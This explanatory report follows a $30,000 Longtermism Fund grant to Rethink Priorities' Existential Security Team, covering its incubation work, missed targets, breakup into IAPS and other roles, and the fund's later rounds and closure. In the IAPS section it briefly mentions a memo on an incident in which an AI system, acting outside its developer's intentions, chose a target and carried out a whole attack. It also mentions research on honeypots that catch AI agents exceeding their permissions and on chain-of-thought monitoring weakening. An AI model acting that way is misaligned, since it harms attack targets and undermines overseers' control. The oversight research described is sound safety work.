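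That project would prepare university students worried about extreme AI risks for careers in US policy. Its founders were due to start work in early January 2024, with about $65,000 in initial funding. The team had also been running its own AI advocacy project since June. Snodin believed this project had helped, but gave no details that would let an outsider judge.

Between April and the beginning of December, incubation took about 2.5 person-years of work, including help from the Special Projects team, and the advocacy project took another 0.4. Snodin estimated very roughly that five similar people working full-time could launch two projects a year. That estimate scales up the 2023 result, which depends on a single project that had not yet started.

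By December the team had decided to stop looking for outside founders by default and to consider other ways of supporting projects, such as running them itself. Snodin gave three main reasons. Money was harder to raise than expected, and funders were particularly sceptical of incubation. Some doubted that a lack of new projects was the main problem, or that founders do well with other people's ideas. They also did not find the team's experience especially compelling.

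The focus on AI made the work harder too. Founders of AI projects often needed specialist knowledge and a strong wish to reduce extreme risks, because a bad project could do real harm. That ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs who were new to the subject. Many of the ideas also needed an existing organisation to take them on, rather than a new one. Snodin still thought AI had been the right choice, since it seemed the most important area.

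The third reason was that the pool of founders was weaker than the team had expected. The evidence for this is thin, as Snodin acknowledged. The team had run only one full search, and it could not offer candidates much financial security.

### The proposal for a scenario analysis group

On 18 December, Rethink Priorities published one of the ideas that the team did not launch, Buhl's proposal for a group to help organisations working on AI risk prepare for sudden changes. The group would choose an event that could plausibly happen in the next five years or so, work out how these organisations should respond, and ask how they actually would. It could compare several scenarios to find gaps worth filling in advance. It would also run simulations in which staff or leaders practised making decisions under pressure.

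Buhl's example scenarios included strong evidence that human-level AI was a year away, a war between the United States and China, and a scandal that left the US government unable to regulate advanced AI. She argued that the field as a whole gains more from planning for such scenarios than any one organisation does, so each organisation has too little reason to pay for it. Two people could test the idea by spending a month on one scenario, which would cost about $16,000 in salaries.

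Buhl also listed objections. The people best able to run the group might do more good by working on AI policy directly. Others had already thought about these questions, so new insights might be hard to find. Experts and leaders might not take part, and without leaders the recommendations would probably change little. The group might also leak sensitive information, give bad advice or distract people from more important work, although she thought most versions of the group carried fairly low risk.

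The staffing objection seems the most serious, because few people have the strategic skill, knowledge of AI governance and trust of the whole field that Buhl wanted. She had spent only about 20 hours on the idea and was "moderately excited" about it. She published it because it was nearly finished, and did not claim it was the team's best idea.

### Targets and results

The May strategy set four targets, and Snodin reviewed them briefly in December.

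| Target | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five detailed project memos | End of June | Late or given lower priority; number finished unknown |
| One piece of strategic research | End of October | Dropped from the team's plan in June |
| One promising new project launched | End of October, later November | Missed; founders due to start in January 2024 |
| Eleven public research outputs or project ideas | End of December | Apparently missed; exact count unknown |

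Snodin wrote that the team would very likely meet the launch target a couple of months late, and that it had fallen behind on its other goals or given them lower priority. The team had probably written at least four memos by December, since a memo normally came before a founder search, but it did not publish them as a set.

The public outputs are hard to count because the team never said exactly what qualified. Rethink Priorities' page of existential security notes includes the list of 20 projects and the scenario proposal. With the three speedruns, the strategy post and Snodin's reflections, the total is seven. Kraprayoon's work on indoor air might add a few more. Snodin evidently did not count each of the 20 ideas as a separate output. Under that count, the team would have passed the target in June.

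Missing these targets does not reflect very badly on the team. Snodin thought they had been quite ambitious, and the team had openly abandoned one of them. The team also came close to meeting the most important target, the launch.

### The team's budget and the grant's share of it

In November 2023, Greig expected Rethink Priorities to spend about $11.4 million that year, with 10% going to existential security. That is about $1.14 million, including a share of the organisation's operations costs. The Longtermism Fund's $30,000 was 2.6% of that $1.14 million, or nine to ten days of spending.

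In July, Rethink Priorities sought $2.5 million for existential security through the end of 2024 and called funding the "key bottleneck" to hiring. The team's managers had time to supervise new staff, but the team had no money to hire any.

The team also asked for money through Manifund for a founder in residence, an entrepreneur it would employ for a year to study one area and then start a project. Commenting on Rethink Priorities' appeal, Austin Chen said he knew of no breakout technology company that had begun this way. Snodin replied that longtermist projects might be different and that they would learn more from a trial than from further theorising. By December the team had not tried the idea, and Snodin wrote that money for such programmes seemed very difficult to get.

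No output from 2023 can be traced to the Longtermism Fund's grant. The team had many large and small donors, and neither Rethink Priorities nor the fund published an account of how the team spent the grant. The staff who wrote the project list and ran the founder search already worked there when the grant was announced, and the team had enough money to pay them for the year. Crediting the grant with 2.6% of everything the team did would only be an accounting convention. If the grant made a difference, it more likely did so by slightly extending how long the team could operate.

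## What became of the team and the fund, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, Snodin wrote that the Existential Security Team was considering its next steps. By then, the other half of Rethink Priorities' Longtermism department, the AI Governance and Strategy team, had become the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). This think tank now has a much higher public profile than the team that received the Longtermism Fund's grant. Some members of the grant-funded team later moved to IAPS, which makes it easy to mistakenly credit the grant with the institute's work.

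### From AI governance team to think tank

In 2022 the AI Governance and Strategy team studied a wide range of questions, including how large language models spread from one developer to another. In 2023 Max Räuker, who had joined from the General Longtermism team, and Michael Aird published a survey on intermediate goals in AI governance. An intermediate goal is worth achieving because it makes a good final outcome more likely, as better security at AI companies might. Clarifying such goals had been the General Longtermism team's secondary purpose, so readers could easily mistake the survey for that team's work.

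By June 2023 the AI governance team had 11 staff and had narrowed its work to four subjects:

- Compute governance, which means controlling access to the chips that advanced AI needs. Erich Grunewald studied whether Chinese companies could make or smuggle enough chips to get around US export controls, and Onni Aarne studied control mechanisms built into the chips.
- China, where Oliver Guest examined the prospects for agreements and unofficial diplomacy on AI risk.
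- Safety practices at AI companies. The team planned recommendations in tiers, with a cheap version for companies to adopt at once and a more demanding one in case risks passed a certain threshold.
- US regulation, at first mainly by advising people in think tanks and government who had better connections.

The team had also decided to do somewhat less work on strategic clarity and more on concrete proposals, partly because AI was changing fast enough to make slower research outdated. Snodin's team, the other half of the department, dropped its own strategic research in the same month.

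IAPS launched with three teams, for AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China, according to its *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. It did not become fully independent of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, whose staff run its operations and whose board it answers to. IAPS says it takes no money from for-profit organisations.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute two grants for salaries and other running costs, one of $2,916,898 and one of $828,049. The smaller grant followed up on support from January 2024, which was probably the larger grant. The two grants total about $3.74 million, or 125 times what the Longtermism Fund gave the General Longtermism team.

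### What the institute has produced

The institute's work on chips has perhaps had the most visible effect on policy. In 2025 its researchers collected evidence that smugglers were taking large numbers of AI chips into China. They also studied location verification, a feature that would let a regulator check where a chip is after its sale. In its review of that year, IAPS (2025) reported that the Chip Security Act drew on its work on location verification, and that another US bill, Stop Stealing our Chips, drew on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. This is the institute's own account, and the ideas in the bills may have come from elsewhere. Still, the research grew out of subjects that Grunewald and Aarne were already studying in mid-2023, on the team that the Longtermism Fund did not support.

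Another large part of IAPS's work concerns AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. It proposed "differential access", in which developers control who can use a model's hacking abilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It described three versions, from promoting wide access to denying it by default, and argued that developers should favour defenders even in the strictest one.

In 2026, IAPS published a national security plan in response to Claude Mythos, which IAPS called Anthropic's most cyber-capable model yet. It also wrote a memo on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IAPS considered this the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out a whole attack by itself. The memo urged Congress to question the entire AI industry about such risks.

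Several of the year's other reports dealt with how outsiders can check on AI companies. One proposed a single standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally before release. The standard was meant to satisfy two American state laws and the European Union's code of practice. Another report set out what contracts should guarantee to independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argued that developers should regularly report how well people can still follow a model's written reasoning, because that method of oversight may be weakening.

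IAPS also trains fellows. In 2025 it chose 29 from more than 5,600 applicants and added 10 staff. Jenny Marron was its executive director, and Peter Wildeford, who co-founded Rethink Priorities, was its chief strategy officer. The institute was still active in 2026. Its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes work on frontier security, compute policy and international strategy. Its careers page lists no open positions.

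### The end of the Existential Security Team

The team broke up around the turn of 2024. Snodin still wrote about it as a working team on 19 December 2023. But Renan Araújo called the Existential Security Team his and Jam Kraprayoon's "previous team" in a Manifund funding request, *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, for a project due to start in early January. He described them both as IAPS researchers.

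Rethink Priorities' website still listed Snodin, Araújo, Buhl, Kraprayoon and Zhang as the team in spring 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024* (2024) records a grant of $2.1 million for several research programmes, including existential security, and for IAPS. The grant shows that a funder still recognised existential security as a programme that year, but not that the original team was still working on it.

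A reader later noticed that Rethink Priorities' website no longer listed anyone under existential security or AI governance, and asked what had happened. Rethink Priorities answered that former members of both teams were "doing their work under a new banner". It did not name the banner, which was most likely IAPS. Rethink Priorities' remaining internal work on AI and existential risk had moved to its Worldview Investigations Team, and it was supporting more than 50 people on AI projects through its Special Projects programme.

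The answer fits some of the staff better than others:

| Person | Role on the team | Later work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renan Araújo | Researcher, later research manager | IAPS, now director of programmes |
| Jam Kraprayoon | Fellow, later research analyst | IAPS, senior researcher |
| Joe O'Brien | Fellow | AI Governance and Strategy team, then IAPS |
| Ben Snodin | Leader from spring 2023 | UK AI Security Institute, METR, SaferAI |
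| Linch Zhang | Leader until spring 2023 | Forethought and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Marie Buhl | Research analyst | Still on the team's web page in spring 2024 |

Araújo first led the institute's international strategy team and now runs its fellowship and other training projects, according to IAPS's staff profiles. Kraprayoon works on AI agents and cyberattacks. O'Brien had moved to the AI governance team by June 2023, well before the Existential Security Team ended. His main subject is transparency from AI developers, according to IAPS's *Joe O’Brien*.

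Snodin, now called Benedict Bruckamp, was a project manager at the UK AI Security Institute and then a contractor for METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems. Bruckamp now leads model evaluations at SaferAI. The listed jobs do not include IAPS. Zhang is a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought and a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (Forethought, *Linch Zhang*). The web page that listed Buhl in spring 2024 also listed two colleagues who had already moved, so it is weak evidence of where she was working then.

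Of the team's last five members, only Araújo and Kraprayoon clearly moved to IAPS. Kraprayoon and O'Brien both worked on differential access there, and O'Brien also worked on the memo about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Kraprayoon's recent work includes IAPS's *Honeypots for AI Agent Insider Threats*, which proposes placing decoys in computer systems to catch AI agents that exceed their permissions.

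Some of the team's ideas may have carried over into its members' later work. Its list of 20 projects had included finding buyers for biodefence technology and developing better tools for monitoring AI. In a 2024 memo listed in IAPS's *Research and News*, Kraprayoon and Bill Anderson-Samways of IAPS recommended that the British government help create a market for AI assurance technology, which looks like a combination of those two ideas. Kraprayoon had written roughly half of the descriptions on the list, so a connection is plausible, but it is only an inference.

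This does not make the Longtermism Fund a funder of IAPS. The grant named the General Longtermism team, while IAPS grew out of the AI Governance and Strategy team and had large grants of its own. Rethink Priorities also said that it does not pass unrestricted donations on to special projects. Any of the $30,000 still unspent when Araújo and Kraprayoon moved could in principle have been transferred with them, but the full sum was less than two weeks of the team's spending in 2023, and there is no evidence of such a transfer.

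### What happened to the team's projects

Araújo's funding request concerned the team's one externally launched project, the programme to prepare students for US policy careers. Its founders were Coby Joseph, who had started a university-based charity, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked at a software start-up. They planned to design and run a pilot over four to six months.

Araújo, one of the people who could distribute money on Manifund's platform, gave the project $25,000 for venues, logistics and contractors. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since the idea came from his former team and he would help govern the project. Rethink Priorities promised up to $50,000 to guarantee the founders' pay and support for up to four months while it looked for other funding.

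The request was more informative than the Longtermism Fund's announcement of a slightly larger sum. It named the people and the costs the money would cover, listed ways the project could fail, and stated that Rethink Priorities could not use the money for anything else. Araújo also argued that the attempt would be worth learning from even if it failed, because nobody else working on existential risk had recruited and paired founders through a formal hiring process.

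Kraprayoon now advises the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to build up the field of AI law and policy. Open Philanthropy reports giving it $846,265 in *The Vista Institute for AI Policy AI Law Field Building*. Vista's aims resemble those of the incubated project, but this and a shared adviser are not enough to show that one became the other.

The two projects from 2022 lasted at least into the team's final months. Carmen Medina replaced Araújo as director of Condor Camp after its pilot and a year of experiments. In spring 2024 Rethink Priorities said on its website that the camp was continuing under its fiscal sponsorship, and listed Successif, formerly EA Pathfinder, among the projects it had helped launch or support. Rethink Priorities has a stake in both projects, and its descriptions do not establish that either is operating in 2026.

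### The fund's second round and new name

The Longtermism Fund announced its next grants in August 2023 and gave nothing to Rethink Priorities this time. Giving What We Can reported five grants, worth $562,000 in total:

- $220,000 to the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, mainly for staff.
- $110,000 to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard for research into how AI models work internally.
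- $100,000 to NTI | Bio for a workshop on discouraging governments from developing biological weapons.
- $80,000 towards the salary of a research director at the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics.
- $52,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for a study of how crises could escalate to nuclear war.

The evaluations project tested whether new AI systems were capable of catastrophic harm, so that developers could be required to prove a dangerous system safe before releasing it. It had already examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. The project is now METR, where Bruckamp later worked.

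Donors could follow up on these grants more easily than on the loosely described one to the General Longtermism team, because three were for a named project or post and the payment to NTI | Bio was explicitly restricted.

Giving What We Can apologised that the report came out two months later than planned. It blamed the delay partly on the process of paying grants, which requires checks on the recipient and a signed agreement. It also admitted that it should not have promised to pay the 2022 grants in January 2023, because those steps were unfinished when it announced the grants. The General Longtermism team may therefore have received its $30,000 later than donors had been told.

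In November 2023 the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and Longview, which already managed its grantmaking, took over its communications too. Giving What We Can told donors that the change would not materially affect how the fund chose grants. By then 598 donors had given the fund more than $750,000.

### Giving What We Can's evaluation

The handover was partly a response to a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had decided to evaluate the organisations whose recommendations it relied on, and one of them ran a fund that Giving What We Can had started, publicised and reported on. The two organisations were also projects of the same charity, Effective Ventures. Townsend, who wrote the evaluation and had helped launch the fund, disclosed these ties at the start. Handing over the communications reduced the conflict from then on, but the evaluation was still not an independent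 assessment of the fund's first year.

Townsend found that Longview had a wide network of advisers, generally considered what would happen without its money, and coordinated with other funders. The grants he examined seemed plausibly very cost-effective. Giving What We Can recommended the fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund, with the other half going to the Long-Term Future Fund. It found no clear reason to prefer either fund. In 2022 Townsend had conceded that the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants were likely to be more cost-effective, but he no longer thought so.

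The evidence behind this was fairly limited. Giving What We Can spent an average of about 10 researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, much of it on planning and discussion. Its researchers lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks and saw the full reasoning for only some of the grants. Townsend described only one of the fund's grants in detail. It was in a technical field, and Longview had made some of the money conditional on the first year's results, so it does not sound like the grant to Rethink Priorities. The evaluation is therefore some evidence that Longview was a competent grantmaker, but almost no evidence about whether this grant was good.

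Townsend also found that Longview had no fixed standard for grants and ranked its options informally. Its staff could forecast a grant's results but did not have to, and they checked those forecasts only when renewing a grant. If a recipient got no second grant, Longview might never have compared its expectations with the outcome.

### Later grants and closure

In 2024 the fund's grants came to about $1.3 million. Longview Philanthropy listed $733,000 for six European civil society organisations working on the EU's AI Act, $210,000 for the Council on Strategic Risks, $150,000 each for the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and $50,000 for Pacific Forum. The Council on Strategic Risks received 14 times its first-round grant, which had been the smallest of that round and half the size of Rethink Priorities'. Rethink Priorities was again not on the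 list, and the Existential Security Team no longer existed.

In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview closed the fund the following year, but donations already in progress could still count towards a final round if they arrived by 30 September 2026. The managers explained in Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview is better suited to advising major donors. They directed supporters to the Risks and Resilience Fund, though they had not evaluated it in depth.

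The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022, and the General Longtermism team's $30,000 was less than 1% of that. The total is respectable for a fund built mostly on small donors, but far short of the GiveWell-like growth that the launch team had hoped for in the best case.

The fund did not follow up on the grant to the General Longtermism team in its next two reports. The August 2023 report covered only new grants, and the progress updates in the 2024 report were about grants made in 2023. Longview promised a final grant report before the end of 2026, which would be its last obvious chance to tell the original 295 donors what their money had paid for.
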